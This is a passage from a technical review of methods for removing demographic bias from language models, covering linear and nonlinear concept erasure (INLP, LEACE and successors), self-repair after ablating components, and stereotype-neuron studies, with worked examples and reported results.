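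Shan and Mueller's own tables show that whether an edit seems to preserve the model's knowledge can depend on the control task. The attribution edit based on race and profession left name recognition almost unchanged, at 94.3%, but raised the error on educational requirements by 19%. The corresponding edit for gender had no effect on name recognition but raised the education error by 34%. Shan and Mueller give no education scores for the two edits behind their headline results, which used features found on names.

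The same question applies to the résumé experiment by Karvonen and Marks. They used MMLU to check for loss of useful knowledge, but few of its questions depend on knowing that a sister is female, so it could easily miss the kind of loss that Veloso and Schütze found. A closer control would use the hiring prompt. One could ask the edited model to write a short note about Tamika Williams, check whether it still uses the pronouns on the résumé, and then ask it whether a degree in electrical engineering meets the job's requirements.

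## What concept erasure guarantees and where the guarantee stops

Of the edits described so far, only concept erasure comes with a mathematical proof. The proof shows that, after the edit, no classifier of a certain type can predict gender from the model's activations. This partly addresses the worry that an edit only hides a bias from the test, but the best-known proofs cover only linear classifiers and hold only at the layer and on the data used to compute the edit.

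### Removing one direction after another

Gonen and Goldberg could recover the old bias from word vectors after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed a single gender direction. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, responded with iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which finds the directions from data and keeps going until none is left:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict gender from the vectors **x**. It scores each vector by the product **w**·**x**, where **w** is the direction it has learned.
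2. Subtract the part of every vector that lies along **w**:
$$\mathbf{x}' = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}}{\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{w}}\,\mathbf{w}$$
Now **w**·**x**′ is zero for everyone, so this classifier is useless.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited vectors and repeat, until no classifier does better than always guessing the more common gender.

Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of removing learned directions from GloVe word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-biased from female-biased words fell from 100% to 49.3%, which is chance. Accuracy was 54.4% after ten rounds, but 80.7% after removing ten directions chosen by hand, such as "woman" minus "man". The edit was less successful on one of Gonen and Goldberg's tests, where the correlation between a profession's old bias and that of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734.

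Ravfogel and colleagues trained 300 classifiers on BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies, and they describe gender as spanning dozens to hundreds of directions. But the number of classifiers may overstate how many times BERT stores gender. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed only the direction that runs from one group's average to the other's. This single projection gave about the same protection against linear classifiers as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the rest of the space less.

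A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the average vectors for women and men differ by 1 on each of two coordinates, and the second coordinate is much noisier. A good classifier relies almost entirely on the first. Projecting out the classifier's direction leaves a difference of about 1 on the second coordinate, so INLP needs another round. Projecting out the diagonal line between the two averages removes both differences at once. The many rounds show redundancy, in that a classifier can usually use another clue to gender when one is removed, but they don't show that an edit has to remove hundreds of directions.

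*Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) looks for a small edit by setting up a contest:

$$\min_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}\;\max_{P}\;\sum_{n}\ell\left(z_n,\;\boldsymbol{\theta}^{\top}P\,\mathbf{x}_n\right)$$

The algorithm alternates between two steps. One adjusts a linear predictor **θ** to reduce its error ℓ in predicting each person's attribute *z*. The other adjusts the projection *P*, which may remove only a fixed number of directions, to increase that error.

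### Why equal averages are enough

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced this search with a formula. They first proved that three conditions are equivalent:

- No linear predictor of the attribute has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss.
- The average representation is the same in every group.
- Every coordinate of the representation has zero covariance with the group label.

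A loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. It is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never more than the average of their penalties. The log loss, which is standard for training classifiers, is convex.

The proof that equal averages are enough takes one line. Let **b** + *A***x** be any linear predictor, and let **μ** be the average of **x** over everyone. Then, within each group *z*,

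$$\mathbb{E}\left[L(\mathbf{b}+A\mathbf{x},\,z)\mid z\right]\;\ge\;L\left(\mathbf{b}+A\,\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{x}\mid z],\,z\right)\;=\;L(\mathbf{b}+A\boldsymbol{\mu},\,z)$$

The inequality follows from applying the definition of convexity to a whole group, and the equality holds because every group's average is **μ**. The right-hand side is the loss from guessing **b** + *A***μ** for everyone, so the predictor can't beat a constant. Conversely, if the averages differ, a predictor can lower its log loss by shifting its predictions slightly in the direction of the difference. The third condition follows because a coordinate's covariance with group membership equals the group's share of the population times the gap between the group's average and the overall average.

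Many edits make the averages equal. LEACE is the one that moves the vectors least, measured by mean squared distance:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - W^{+}\,P_{W\Sigma_{xz}}\,W\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

Here Σ*ₓₓ* is the covariance matrix of **x**, and Σ*ₓ𝓏* contains the covariances between **x** and the group label. The whitening matrix *W*, the (pseudo)inverse square root of Σ*ₓₓ*, rescales the data so that it varies equally in all directions. *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that covary with the label, and *W*⁺ undoes the whitening.

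With only two groups, and if Σ*ₓₓ* has an inverse, the formula reduces to something easier to read. Let **δ** be the difference between the two averages:

$$r(\mathbf{x}) = \mathbf{x} - \frac{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})}{\boldsymbol{\delta}^{\top}\Sigma_{xx}^{-1}\boldsymbol{\delta}}\;\boldsymbol{\delta}$$

The fraction measures how far **x** leans toward one group, giving less weight to noisy coordinates. The edit subtracts that multiple of **δ** from **x**, so the difference between the two groups' averages becomes **δ** − **δ** = 0.

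LEACE makes a much smaller edit than INLP. To remove information about 18 parts of speech from BERT, Belrose and colleagues deleted 17 dimensions with LEACE. They also ran 20 rounds of INLP, which deleted 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict the part of speech better than by always guessing the most common one.

On the biographies, LEACE lowered the profession classifier's accuracy only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classifier to the edited vectors, the difference rose to 0.158. This is consistent with the theorem because LEACE equalizes averages over all men and all women, while this measure compares men and women within the same profession.

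The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the edit. As He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, a linear probe trained and tested on that data must score exactly at chance. Such a score therefore confirms only that the edit was computed correctly.

### An attribute that survives perfect linear erasure

Consider four people, two from each group, whose representations have two coordinates.

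| Representation | Group | Sum of coordinates | Product of coordinates | "Yes" if the sum exceeds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | A | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| (−1, −1) | A | −2 | 1 | No |
| (1, −1) | B | 0 | −1 | No |
| (−1, 1) | B | 0 | −1 | No |

Both groups average (0, 0), so the guarantee already holds and LEACE would change nothing. But the product of the coordinates identifies the group every time. A later MLP layer could also identify the group with two neurons, one that outputs the sum of the coordinates when it is positive and one that outputs the sum with its sign flipped when it is negative. Their outputs add up to 2 for everyone in group A and 0 for everyone in group B.

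Even a linear rule can get more answers right than chance here. Guessing "A" when the sum exceeds 1 is right for three of the four people. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns loss. If we use the sum minus 1 as the score of a logistic classifier, the average log loss is about 1.00, compared with 0.69 for predicting 50–50 for everyone. The one confident mistake, about (−1, −1), adds more loss than the three right answers remove.

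The distinction matters for hiring because an interview decision depends on whether a score passes a threshold. The average sum is zero in both groups, but under the rule in the last column, half of group A and nobody in group B gets a "Yes". So LEACE can equalize two groups' average scores without equalizing their interview rates, even if everything after the edit is linear.

Real representations contain information that linear methods miss. After 35 rounds of INLP, a small neural network still told male-biased from female-biased words with 85.0% accuracy, although another nonlinear classifier that Ravfogel and colleagues tried did no better than chance. He and colleagues applied LEACE to photographs of faces, using four image models and 85 pairs of attributes. They measured how often a classifier ranks a random person who has an attribute above a random person who doesn't, where 0.5 is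 chance. On new photographs, linear classifiers scored 0.54 to 0.55 and small neural networks 0.86 to 0.90.

Like any probe scores, these don't show that a model uses the attribute. A language model's later layers were trained on unedited activations, so they may not use the information that remains after the edit.

### Getting the attribute back from other tokens

An edit at one point in a model also doesn't block the other routes that information can take. If someone erases gender from the last token of the hiring prompt at layer 10, an attention head in layer 11 can copy it back from "Tamika" or "she" in the résumé.

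Erasing gender from every token at layer 10 would block that route, but the edited vector for "Tamika" probably still identifies the name, and later layers might infer the gender from it again. Elazar and colleagues found something similar when they used INLP to remove part-of-speech information from one BERT layer and then trained probes on the layers after it. When they removed the information from any of the first seven layers, later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. When they removed it from the upper layers, later probes lost 17 to 46 points, perhaps because fewer layers remained to rebuild it. When they hid the word itself from BERT, later layers recovered much less of the information removed from the lower layers.

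Belrose and colleagues therefore apply LEACE at every layer, a procedure they call concept scrubbing. An edit at one layer changes the activations that all later layers receive, so they work from the first layer onward, computing each edit from activations that already reflect the earlier edits. Edits computed separately on the unedited model would no longer match the activations they were meant to equalize.

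Scrubbing parts of speech from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions left it at 0.69. An older method with the same linear guarantee raised the loss to 3.24, so edits with the same guarantee can differ greatly in how much else they destroy. Belrose and colleagues did not scrub gender or race from a language model, and they call for tests on concepts much narrower than part of speech.

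### When gender is correlated with qualifications

Erasing an attribute also removes some of the information correlated with it. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proves that methods like INLP can do this even when gender and the task have separate coordinates and the gender coordinates alone predict gender perfectly. A probe could ignore the task coordinates, but it usually uses them because classifiers tend to settle on the boundary with the widest margin around the hardest examples. If the task coordinates help even slightly with those examples, using them widens the margin.

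An INLP step that removes the wrong direction can make a fair screening rule unfair. Suppose each candidate has a qualification coordinate and a gender coordinate, and the probe's direction is (0.6, 0.8) when it should be (0, 1). Two equally qualified candidates start at (0.5, 1) and (0.5, −1), and one INLP step moves them to (−0.16, 0.12) and (0.80, −0.60). A rule that accepts anyone with a positive qualification coordinate would accept both candidates before the edit, but only the second afterward.

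Kumar and colleagues tested this on classifiers that they had trained not to use the concept, so a good removal method should have left them unchanged. On tweets labelled with the author's gender or race, INLP eventually pushed the classifiers' accuracy below 60% whenever the concept was correlated with the task. Stopping early could be worse, since in a synthetic task a classifier that had ignored the concept came to depend on it, and changing the concept then shifted its predictions by about 25%. Adversarial training, in which a network learns its task while also learning to make a probe fail, did not significantly reduce reliance on gender and race in the tweets. However, Kumar and colleagues kept the final classifier fixed in the main INLP tests, whereas Ravfogel and colleagues retrain it after the projection.

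LEACE doesn't use a probe, but He and colleagues show that it can't escape the correlation either. Let *y* be 1 for qualified candidates and 0 for the rest, let *q* be the share who are qualified, and let *z* be 1 for men. Then

$$\operatorname{Cov}(\mathbf{x},z) = (1-q)\,\mathbf{c}_0 + q\,\mathbf{c}_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\boldsymbol{\mu}_1-\boldsymbol{\mu}_0)$$

where **c**₁ and **c**₀ are the covariances between the representation and gender within the qualified and unqualified groups, ρ₁ and ρ₀ are the shares of men in those groups, and **μ**₁ and **μ**₀ are the groups' average representations. Linear erasure sets the left side to zero. If men are more common among the qualified, and the representation still separates qualified from unqualified candidates on average, the last term is not zero. Then **c**₀ and **c**₁ can't both be zero, which means that gender is still linearly detectable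 among candidates with the same qualifications.

Suppose 80% of men and 40% of women in the data are qualified, and a fair score gives 1 to the qualified and 0 to everyone else. Men then average 0.8 and women 0.4. An edit that equalizes the averages by a simple shift would score every woman 0.4 above an equally qualified man. Some employers might want that as a correction for unequal opportunity, but it is different from ignoring gender.

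He and colleagues measured how much erasure reduces task performance on 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had treatment. The two are strongly correlated, since 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. The table uses the same ranking score as before, where 0.5 is chance. TC-LEACE, their variant, removes **c**₀ and **c**₁ instead of the overall covariance.

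| | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a collapsed lung (linear classifier) | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting a tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Detecting a tube among all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |

LEACE lost much more accuracy on the diagnosis than TC-LEACE and hid the tube no better among patients with the same diagnosis. An auditor who looked only at the last row would still choose LEACE. But the advantage of TC-LEACE depends on a strong correlation between the task label and the erased concept. Across the 85 pairs of facial attributes, most of them weakly correlated, its benefit for the task was not statistically significant after correcting for multiple tests. Ravfogel and colleagues had anticipated the problem in their work on biographies, where they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession.

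*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) adds to LEACE the condition that the edit must not change the covariance between the representation and the task label. By the formula above, this method has to leave gender detectable among equally qualified candidates whenever gender and qualification are correlated. The paper reports that linear classifiers retrained on the method's output performed almost exactly like those retrained after LEACE. The added condition may help more inside a language model, where nobody retrains the later layers.

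The artificial scenarios that Karvonen and Marks used largely avoid the conflict, because ρ₁ and ρ₀ are nearly equal in such data and the term that causes the conflict almost vanishes. This is a good reason to compute an edit from matched examples rather than from an employer's past applicants. However, an edit computed this way is not guaranteed to make the averages equal on real résumés.

### Erasing what linear methods miss

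The next step is to remove nonlinear information too. An early attempt, *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), ran the adversarial game in a space of nonlinear functions defined by a kernel. Belrose and colleagues note that protection against one kernel did not carry over well to others.

In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) try to make the representation statistically independent of the attribute. They measure dependence with HSIC, which adds up the squared strengths of every association between smooth functions of the representation and functions of the attribute. For suitable kernels, HSIC is zero exactly when the two are independent. Obliviator trains a series of small networks that lower HSIC step by step while preserving as much other information as possible. In six comparisons on BERT, a nonlinear classifier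 still beat chance by 8 to 14 percentage points after the best earlier method was applied, but performed close to chance after Obliviator.

Erasure also removes useful information. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) compared Obliviator with its own method on the biographies.

| Model | Accuracy at guessing gender after erasure | Profession accuracy, Obliviator | Profession accuracy, Simai and colleagues |
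|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% (near chance) | 56–61% | 74% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | 56–65% | 70% |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 57% | 50–70% | 76% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | about 63% | 66–74% | 81% |

The loss of accuracy from nonlinear erasure has shrunk quickly, and part of the trade-off that looked unavoidable was a weakness of the methods. Akbari and colleagues found that the trade-off also depends on the model and the data. Obliviator lost little accuracy when it used DeepSeek's representations and had profession labels to guide the erasure. The trade-off got worse as they made race and sentiment more strongly correlated in a set of tweets.

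Simai and colleagues train an encoder that turns the representation *X* into an erased version *Z*, and a decoder that has to reconstruct *X* from *Z* and the person's gender *C*. The training objective is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert X - d(Z, C)\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z, C)$$

averaged over the data. Because the decoder receives gender separately, *Z* doesn't need to contain it, but it does need everything else. They prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and *Z* is fully independent of *C*, then *Z* keeps as much information about *X* as any gender-free representation could.

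The proof assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of gender, which is false for professions. In simulations, small violations of this assumption did only slight harm. The proof also describes an ideal result that training may not reach, as Simai and colleagues acknowledge. A language model's later layers can't use *Z* directly, so someone would have to decode it back into an ordinary activation, with the same value of *C* for every candidate. When Simai and colleagues steered a model's text away from toxic language, they found that repeatedly replacing activations with decoded ones could let reconstruction errors build up, so they added only the difference between two decoded versions.

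Other work suggests that full nonlinear erasure will remain difficult. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) found that strong erasure often meant removing a large part of the space, and that past a certain point, further removal did considerable damage while hiding little more of the concept. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives an edit that erases a concept perfectly, but only for representations with a finite set of possible values whose distribution is known. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical edit can prevent every nonlinear classifier from detecting a concept without destroying other information, unless the editor knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the concept could be encrypted, and the editor would have to break the encryption to find it.

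Even making a representation fully independent of gender would not ensure that a model treats equally qualified candidates alike. He et al. prove that if gender and qualifications are correlated, any representation that is independent of gender and still informative about qualifications must reveal something about gender once the qualifications are known. The same thing can happen without a correlation. Suppose half of the candidates are women, half of each gender have degrees, and an edited activation takes one value for men with degrees and women without them, and another value for everyone else. The activation alone reveals nothing about gender, but a later layer that read the degree from another part of the résumé could combine the two and recover gender exactly.

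## Whether other components take over after an ablation

Ablating the attention heads or neurons that push a model toward "Yes" for Tamika Williams may not close the hiring gap, because other parts of the model can also produce it. Researchers often call this compensation, a term that covers both redundancy and self-repair. In redundancy, several components carried the signal before the edit, and the remaining ones still carry it. In self-repair, later components change their output because an earlier one is gone. Neither involves changing the weights, unlike relearning the bias in further training.

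Redundant components are active when the model runs normally, so a thorough search could find them before the edit. Components that take over only after an ablation may look irrelevant until then.

### The direct effect minus the total effect

A head's direct effect is what its output adds straight to the final logits while everything else stays the same. The total effect of ablating it is how much the output changes when all the later components can respond. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure self-repair by comparing the two:

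$$\text{self-repair} = \text{direct effect} - \text{total effect of ablation}$$

Suppose the hiring gap between Williams and Baker is 10 points, and one head directly contributes 6 of them. If ablating the head leaves a gap of 4, the total effect is 6 and nothing compensated, because other components were already producing the remaining 4 points. If the gap is 8, the total effect is 2, so other components restored 4 points. If the gap is 1, the total effect is 9 and the self-repair is −3, meaning that later components had been using the head's output to widen the gap.

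Researchers do this arithmetic in logits because components' contributions to a logit add up, unlike their contributions to an interview rate. Arora and colleagues' completeness score can't make the same distinction because it measures only how much of a behaviour remains without the circuit.

The measure suits components that directly affect the answer. A head that carries information about "Tamika" to the end of the prompt may have almost no direct effect, because later layers must still turn that information into a "Yes". Ablating it could have a large total effect even if another head had partly replaced it, and the formula would then give a negative number. Much of the demographic inference in a hiring decision probably happens in early and middle layers, where this measure is least informative.

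### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, came across self-repair while studying how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three attention heads, which they called name movers, copy "Mary" to the output. To check for others, they replaced the output of all three with averages from sentences about unrelated people. The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" fell by only 5%, because other heads were now copying the name.

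They selected the eight most influential of these as "backup name movers". Four of the eight had already behaved much like name movers before the ablation, so redundancy cannot always be clearly distinguished from self-repair. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) later measured the backups' contribution in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Ablating the three name movers reduced the logit difference by 11%, from 2.57 to 2.29. Ablating them together with the eight backups did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the heads' separate effects.

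Wang and colleagues suspected that this self-repair came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and could train the rest to work without them. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. In their examples, ablating one attention layer made another, a few layers later, contribute more to the answer.

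The second change was in some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer but lowered it less after the ablation. Together the two changes restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the model. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones, the pattern described above.

### How later components restore the output

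Rushing and Nanda extended this work from whole layers and narrow tasks to single heads and ordinary text, using up to a million tokens for each model. They found self-repair in many later heads across several model families, but it was incomplete on average and very erratic. For some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head. For some heads, the direct effect had no clear relation to the damage from ablation.

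Part of the repair comes from layer normalization. Before a model computes its logits, it divides the final vector by a number *S* that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number *S*′ and everything that remains gets larger. For a head in the last layer of a model where nothing else can respond, the change in the right answer's logit is

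$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. If *S*/*S*′ is 1.02 and the right answer leads another by 10 logits, the first term adds 0.2 to the lead although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect. They treat the figure as a rough indication, and elsewhere they describe it as up to 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. The choice of ablation also matters. For one head that they examined closely, *S*/*S*′ exceeded 1 on 91% of tokens when they substituted its output from unrelated text, and on every token when they set it to zero.

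Normalization should matter less for a hiring gap, which is a difference between two candidates. If it enlarges the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by 2% for both Williams and Baker, a remaining gap of 4 between them becomes 4.08. It could restore much more of the gap only if it rescaled by different amounts for the two candidates.

Another part of the compensation comes from components that cancel some of what earlier ones wrote. Say a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, for a net effect of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the ablation lowers the logit by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often account for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, the top neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But which neurons mattered varied with the text. In Pythia-160M,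 no neuron was among the ten most important for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens studied. If the same is true of bias, researchers could not draw up one short list of backup neurons and ablate those too.

### Backups that switch on, or opposition that stops

The cancelling neurons raise the possibility that an apparent reaction to damage is only the end of some opposition. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that this explains self-repair in general. They had four chat models judge whether statements were true or false, and in each model they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the verdict. They then varied the neurons' signal gradually. The signal was normal at a dose λ of 1, neutral between true and false at 0, and set at −1 to its value from a matching statement with the opposite answer.

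A backup that switches on in an emergency should do nothing until the signal is weak enough and then start contributing. Ahmad and colleagues found a straight line instead. Between doses of 1 and −1, the contribution of a later unit *r* was approximately

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero. The slope was negative for 52 of these, so those units opposed the main neurons even in the undamaged model. Lines fitted to three doses predicted each unit's contributions at intermediate doses to within about 9% of its range.

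This account can accommodate backups that seem dormant. A unit whose own contribution is 2 and whose slope is −2 contributes 2 − 2 = 0 at the normal dose and 2 when the signal is gone. In an ablation experiment, it would look like a backup switching on, although it followed the same rule throughout. Seven of the ten GPT-2 heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test on the sentences about Mary and John fitted a line, all with negative slopes. However, their main evidence comes from one kind of judgment at one token, and they selected units for having weights that promote or suppress words about truth and falsity. The proportion of units that oppose the signal could be quite different elsewhere.

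Components often oppose each other even when nothing has been ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared what successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, and reversed more when that layer had written more. The average cosine between neighbouring layers' contributions was about −0.2, compared with about 0 for unrelated contributions. The study did not find this pattern in GPT-2, where the best-known backup heads were found, so compensation may work differently in current models.

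Editing a model can also increase its bias when components oppose each other. If a head increases the model's preference for Williams and a later neuron reduces it, ablating only the neuron will strengthen that preference. This might be why one edit in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* nearly doubled race bias, but we can't tell because the study recorded only the net change.

Whatever the mechanism, Gong and colleagues offer a way to find the components responsible. They ablate a known set of heads *S*, then measure how much more each remaining head *u* matters than it did before:

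$$\text{score}_u = \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ after removing } S \;-\; \text{effect of ablating } u \text{ alone}$$

On GPT-2 Small, this score ranked a randomly chosen backup name mover above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best attribution method that used only the intact model reached 67%. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the score's figure from 94% to 40%, so the score did not just identify heads that matter more in any damaged model.

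A researcher could apply this to hiring by ablating the located heads, searching for components whose effect on the gap has grown, and ablating those as well. The procedure resembles INLP's repeated rounds and has a similar drawback, because each round may remove more of what the model needs for other tasks.

### Compensation in small and large models

The most detailed recent measurements suggest that larger models compensate less for an ablation. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) ablated the heads that retrieve the right name in six Pythia models trained on the same data. They adjusted each ablation to remove a direct effect of roughly 0.8 logits, then tested it on 2,000 new prompts. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

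| Model size (parameters) | Direct effect removed | Fall in the right name's lead | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.797 | −0.067 | 108% |
| 1 billion | 0.795 | −0.226 | 128% |
| 1.4 billion | 0.756 | −0.027 | 104% |
| 2.8 billion | 0.888 | 0.476 | 46% |
| 6.9 billion | 0.829 | 0.561 | 32% |
| 12 billion | 0.851 | 0.581 | 32% |

Ablating heads that supported the correct name slightly increased the three smaller models' preference for it. The equivalent in hiring would be if ablating a head that favours Williams widened the gap.

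Gupta and colleagues attribute part of the difference to heads that lower the score of whichever name the model is about to predict. In the smallest model, these heads lowered the right name's score by about 1.1 logits, a quarter of its normal lead, so there was a lot of suppression that could ease after an ablation. In the largest, they lowered it by only 0.2. The 12-billion-parameter model still compensated, though. When the researchers held these heads and the main backup heads at their normal outputs to stop them from adjusting, the loss from the ablation rose from 0.58 to 1.02 logits.

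An edit can set off compensation without removing a head completely. In the 410-million-parameter model, Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten heads to 4 bits, using a deliberately crude method. The heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70 logits, but the right name's lead fell by only 0.54.

Ablations may not work better in the large models that employers are likely to use. McGrath and colleagues found about 70% repair in a model of 7 billion parameters, against 32% here for one of almost the same size. They studied facts instead of names and ablated whole layers instead of selected heads. Because the figures differ so much between two simple tasks, neither is a good guide to how much of a hiring bias would return.

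### Neurons that reveal a stereotype without producing it

*Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?* (D'Souza, 2026) reports a result about demographic bias that looks like compensation. The study trained a probe on attention head outputs to distinguish stereotyped StereoSet sentences from their non-stereotyped counterparts. The probe was right about 73% of the time for GPT-2 Small and 80% for Llama-3.2-1B.

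D'Souza then ranked individual neurons (here, single coordinates of the heads' outputs) by how much each improved the probe's accuracy, averaged over many random orders of adding them. Removing around 5% of the neurons reduced the probe's accuracy to chance. But when D'Souza zeroed about 400 top-ranked neurons in the models themselves, the average stereotype score, for which 50 is ideal, moved only from 55.97 to 55.85 in GPT-2 and from 58.22 to 57.68 in Llama.

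D'Souza attributes this to redundancy. On this account, many neurons contribute to the direction in the residual stream that represents the stereotype, so the remaining neurons still produce it after 400 are removed. Attention heads could also retrieve the stereotype again from the token embeddings. In support, D'Souza found that a probe given only GPT-2's token embeddings was right 73% of the time.

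A simpler explanation is that the probe relied on neurons that the model doesn't use to choose its words. D'Souza ranked the neurons by their value to the probe, not by their effect on the output. Elazar and colleagues had already shown, for grammatical information, that what is useful to a probe can have little effect on the output.

The probe's task also differed from the model's, because the probe received activations from complete sentences, including the word that made them stereotyped. If one sentence ends in "dirty" and the other in "clean", a probe can often identify the stereotype without using any information about whom the sentence describes. The stereotype score depends on the probability the model assigns to "dirty" before the word appears in its input, so a neuron that responds to the word afterwards may not have helped to predict it.

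The embedding result fits this explanation at least as well as it fits D'Souza's. An embedding identifies a word, so 73% accuracy shows that word choice alone is often enough to identify a stereotyped sentence. The probe on GPT-2's attention heads did no better, even though it could use everything the heads had computed about the context.

Research that chose components by their effect on the output also supports this. Veloso and Schütze made stereotyped answers much less likely in a larger Llama model by zeroing only 50 neurons, and Vig and colleagues found that just ten attention heads in GPT-2 Small matched the effect of all the heads on gender bias. However, StereoSet may miss some changes in bias. Jahan's edit to GPT-2 reduced its pronoun gap while its StereoSet score got slightly worse, so an unchanged score doesn't prove that an edit had no effect on bias.

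In a separate experiment, D'Souza looked for neurons whose activation was much higher for stereotyped words than for the alternatives. Some ratios exceeded 700,000, yet zeroing the top neurons one at a time changed the likelihood of the stereotype by 0.03% or less on average. A high ratio is weak evidence that a neuron is important, because an unremarkable activation of 0.5 gives a ratio of 500,000 if the activation for the other word is 0.000001. Here too, the neurons may have been the wrong ones to ablate.

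D'Souza's data can't rule out redundancy. To test for it, researchers could rank neurons by their contribution to the logit difference between the stereotyped word and its alternative, then ablate larger and larger sets. If ablating a small set removes most of the bias, the probe had picked the wrong neurons. If the bias falls slowly and in line with the direct effects removed, many neurons each contribute part of it. Self-repair would appear as a large direct effect with a much smaller total effect, but D'Souza did not measure direct effects.

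### How much of this applies to demographic bias

No published study appears to have measured self-repair for demographic bias. The percentages above come from completing sentences with names, recalling facts and predicting ordinary text. Studies that ablate parts of a biased model usually report how much bias remains. This measurement doesn't separate what other components already contributed to the bias from what they began contributing in response to the ablation.

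Prama and colleagues found that patching the top-ranked edges reduced their bias score more in each larger model. We would expect this trend if larger models compensated less, but the damage that the patching did to the models' language could also produce it.

The missing experiment could be done with open models. For each pair of résumés, one would measure how much each component directly contributes to the gap between Williams and Baker in the "Yes" minus "No" logit difference, then ablate the located heads and measure again. The other components' contributions that are present in both runs are redundancy, and the changes in their contributions after the ablation are self-repair. It would be best to replace the heads' outputs with outputs from other résumés instead of zeros, and to calculate separately the part of the change due to normalization.

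Karvonen and Marks's edit neutralizes race and gender at every layer. A quicker test could apply it at only one layer and compare the remaining gap with the gap left by the full edit. This would show how much of the bias comes back through later layers, but not whether those layers were responding to the edit or would have added the same signal anyway.

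## Whether locating a bias shows which weights to change

A company that wants to distribute a less biased model as an ordinary file, with no edit to apply each time it runs, has to change some of the model's billions of weights. The natural way to choose them is to find where the model stores the bias, but this approach did badly in a well-known test on facts rather than biases.

### Editing a fact where the model doesn't store it

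By 2023, leading methods for changing a fact in a language model relied on causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to choose which layers to edit. For example, a model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" with a probability of 92.3%. Random noise added to the vectors for "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The experimenter then restores the original output *v* of a few neighbouring MLPs at one token and measures how much of the probability returns:

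$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise},\, v\ \text{restored}) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

A large effect means that those MLPs carry the fact.

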